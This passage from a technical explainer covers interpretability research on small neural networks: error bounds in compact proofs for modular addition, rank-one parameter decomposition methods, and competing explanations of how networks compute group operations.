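| Group similar inputs and assume the worst in each group | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with low-rank attention | 67.5% | 4 million |
| The same, with errors bounded only by singular values | 28.4% | 4 million |

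Most of the reduction in computation comes from splitting the network into parts. The low-rank step doesn't reduce the number of operations at this size, but it makes the computation needed to check attention grow more slowly as the vocabulary and network get larger. The drop from 67.5% to 28.4% comes entirely from a cruder way of bounding the error, since the network and the low-rank approximation are the same in both cases. The guarantee also tended to be better for networks whose attention table was closer to rank one.

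The errors cause more trouble when multiplying the matrices together would take too much computation for the proof. The attention table is a product of four matrices (the embedding, W_Q, W_K and the embedding again), and removing the strongest directions from each leaves an error. In one network, Gross and colleagues compared the actual effect of the combined error with two bounds on it. Neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale.

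| Method | Largest change in a difference between scores |
|---|---|
| Actual value | 1.85 |
| Multiply the four errors, then take the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four errors | 43 |

The real error is about a quarter of the gap between neighbours and is harmless. The last bound is more than six times the gap, so a proof that relies on it can't rule out that the network attends more to 50 than to 56. The bound is loose because it assumes that the strongest output direction of each error matrix lines up with the strongest input direction of the next. Random errors rarely line up like this, but a proof has to allow for it unless it can be excluded with little computation. Gross and colleagues consider this compounding a key obstacle to compact proofs, and it would probably get worse with more layers.

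The few directions found in modular addition would therefore not be enough for a proof. Mehendale and Chopra's d_out limits the total change in the outputs over all test inputs, so the outputs could still change a lot on a few of them. A proof needs a limit for each input it counts as correct. It also has to handle the ReLU, which low rank doesn't simplify. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) made progress on the ReLU by treating the hidden units as sample points in a numerical integral. The sum over units approximates the integral, and standard error bounds limit how far the MLP can be from the ideal formula.

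More recent verification work has moved to language models and does not rely on low rank. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) formally bounds how much layers of GPT-2 differ from the simpler networks that researchers substitute for them. Training the substitutes with verification in mind reduced the gap by 90%. Each guarantee covers only one layer, so covering a whole model would still require combining them, and errors could compound again in that step.

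### Splitting weights into rank-one parts

The SVD splits a matrix into rank-one parts, but those parts don't necessarily match the separate operations the matrix performs. Suppose a matrix maps three input features to three equal-length vectors in a plane, 120° apart, and each input contains only one feature. The matrix performs three operations, but its rank is 2. The SVD returns two perpendicular directions that mix the three operations, and because the two singular values are equal, the choice of directions is arbitrary.

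Parameter decomposition looks for parts that correspond to jobs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version in which each part is a complete set of network weights. The parts have to add up to the original network, and each input should need only a few of them. The method assumes that a network's mechanisms add together in this way, which may not be true of every network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach cheaper by using rank-one matrices:

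W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Unlike singular directions, these parts don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the rank of W. In the example with three arrows, the right answer has three parts. During training, the method learns to predict which parts matter for each input. It tests each prediction by randomly weakening the other parts, and if the output changes, the prediction was wrong.

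*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* recovered the known mechanisms in all its toy models. One of these models had mechanisms spread over several layers, and the earlier method could hardly decompose it. But the new method splits any mechanism that needs several directions or layers into pieces. The design of the toy models showed which pieces belonged together, but in an ordinary network researchers would have to work this out. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), a related method called Local Loss Landscape Decomposition allows parts of higher rank and finds them from gradients instead of weights.

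Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the rank-one approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They searched for the combination of unneeded parts whose deletion would damage the output most, instead of weakening such parts at random. This is close to the worst-case reasoning in a compact proof, but the search can miss the worst combination, so it isn't a proof. Many of the resulting parts had recognizable roles. For example, two work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Parts in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. They also edited some parts by hand, which changed the model's predictions about emotions as intended. This is good evidence that those parts do what they seem to do, but nobody has a list of the model's true mechanisms to check the whole decomposition against.

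Modular addition would be a useful test of the decomposition because its circuit is known, but it may also be a difficult one. The decomposition works best when different inputs use different parts of the network, whereas the Fourier algorithm uses every key frequency for every sum. Within one frequency, any other pair of waves a quarter cycle apart could replace the cosine and sine. The decomposition might therefore find the right subspace without finding a unique way to divide it.

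### Same directions, different algorithms

Even a complete list of the important directions doesn't determine the algorithm. The clock and pizza algorithms both use two directions per frequency but multiply the numbers differently, so measuring the rank of the embedding wouldn't distinguish them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* notes that how freely a network's attention varies can affect which one it learns, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes a class of solutions that mix the two.

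The clearest evidence comes from networks that combine permutations of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the directions these networks use are entries of representation matrices, but did not explain how the ReLU units multiply the matrices. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. In the standard representation, permutations move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each hidden unit compares one pair of these points, and together the units give the correct answer the highest score.

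Wu and colleagues then turned this explanation into a compact proof. For each of 100 trained networks, they built an ideal version that follows the explanation exactly and calculated its margin. They counted an input as correct only if the margin was larger than the greatest possible difference between the real and ideal outputs. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to test every input. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of those deviated from the explanation. Yet all 100 had the structure that Chughtai and colleagues described, as well as the coset structure from the competing explanation. A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

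A failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, since the bounds may just be too loose. But deletion experiments can support a wrong explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments that had supported the coset account on a network where they knew it couldn't be right, and the results still supported it. Truncation tests have a similar limit, because they show which directions a network depends on but not what it computes with them.

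The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn the standard representation far more often than its product with the sign representation. The number of directions can't explain this, because both representations take 16. The standard representation needs only 25 hidden units, one for each ordered pair of its five points, while the product needs at least ten points and therefore at least 100 units.

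Networks can also carry out the same calculation in different directions. The 60 strongest directions of W_1 in any two of Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs overlapped no more than random subspaces would. But when they rotated one network's hidden activity to match another's, the second network's output weights could decode it with 96% accuracy, compared with 1% without the rotation. The rotation didn't help with networks trained on multiplication or random labels, so rotation alone doesn't explain the match.
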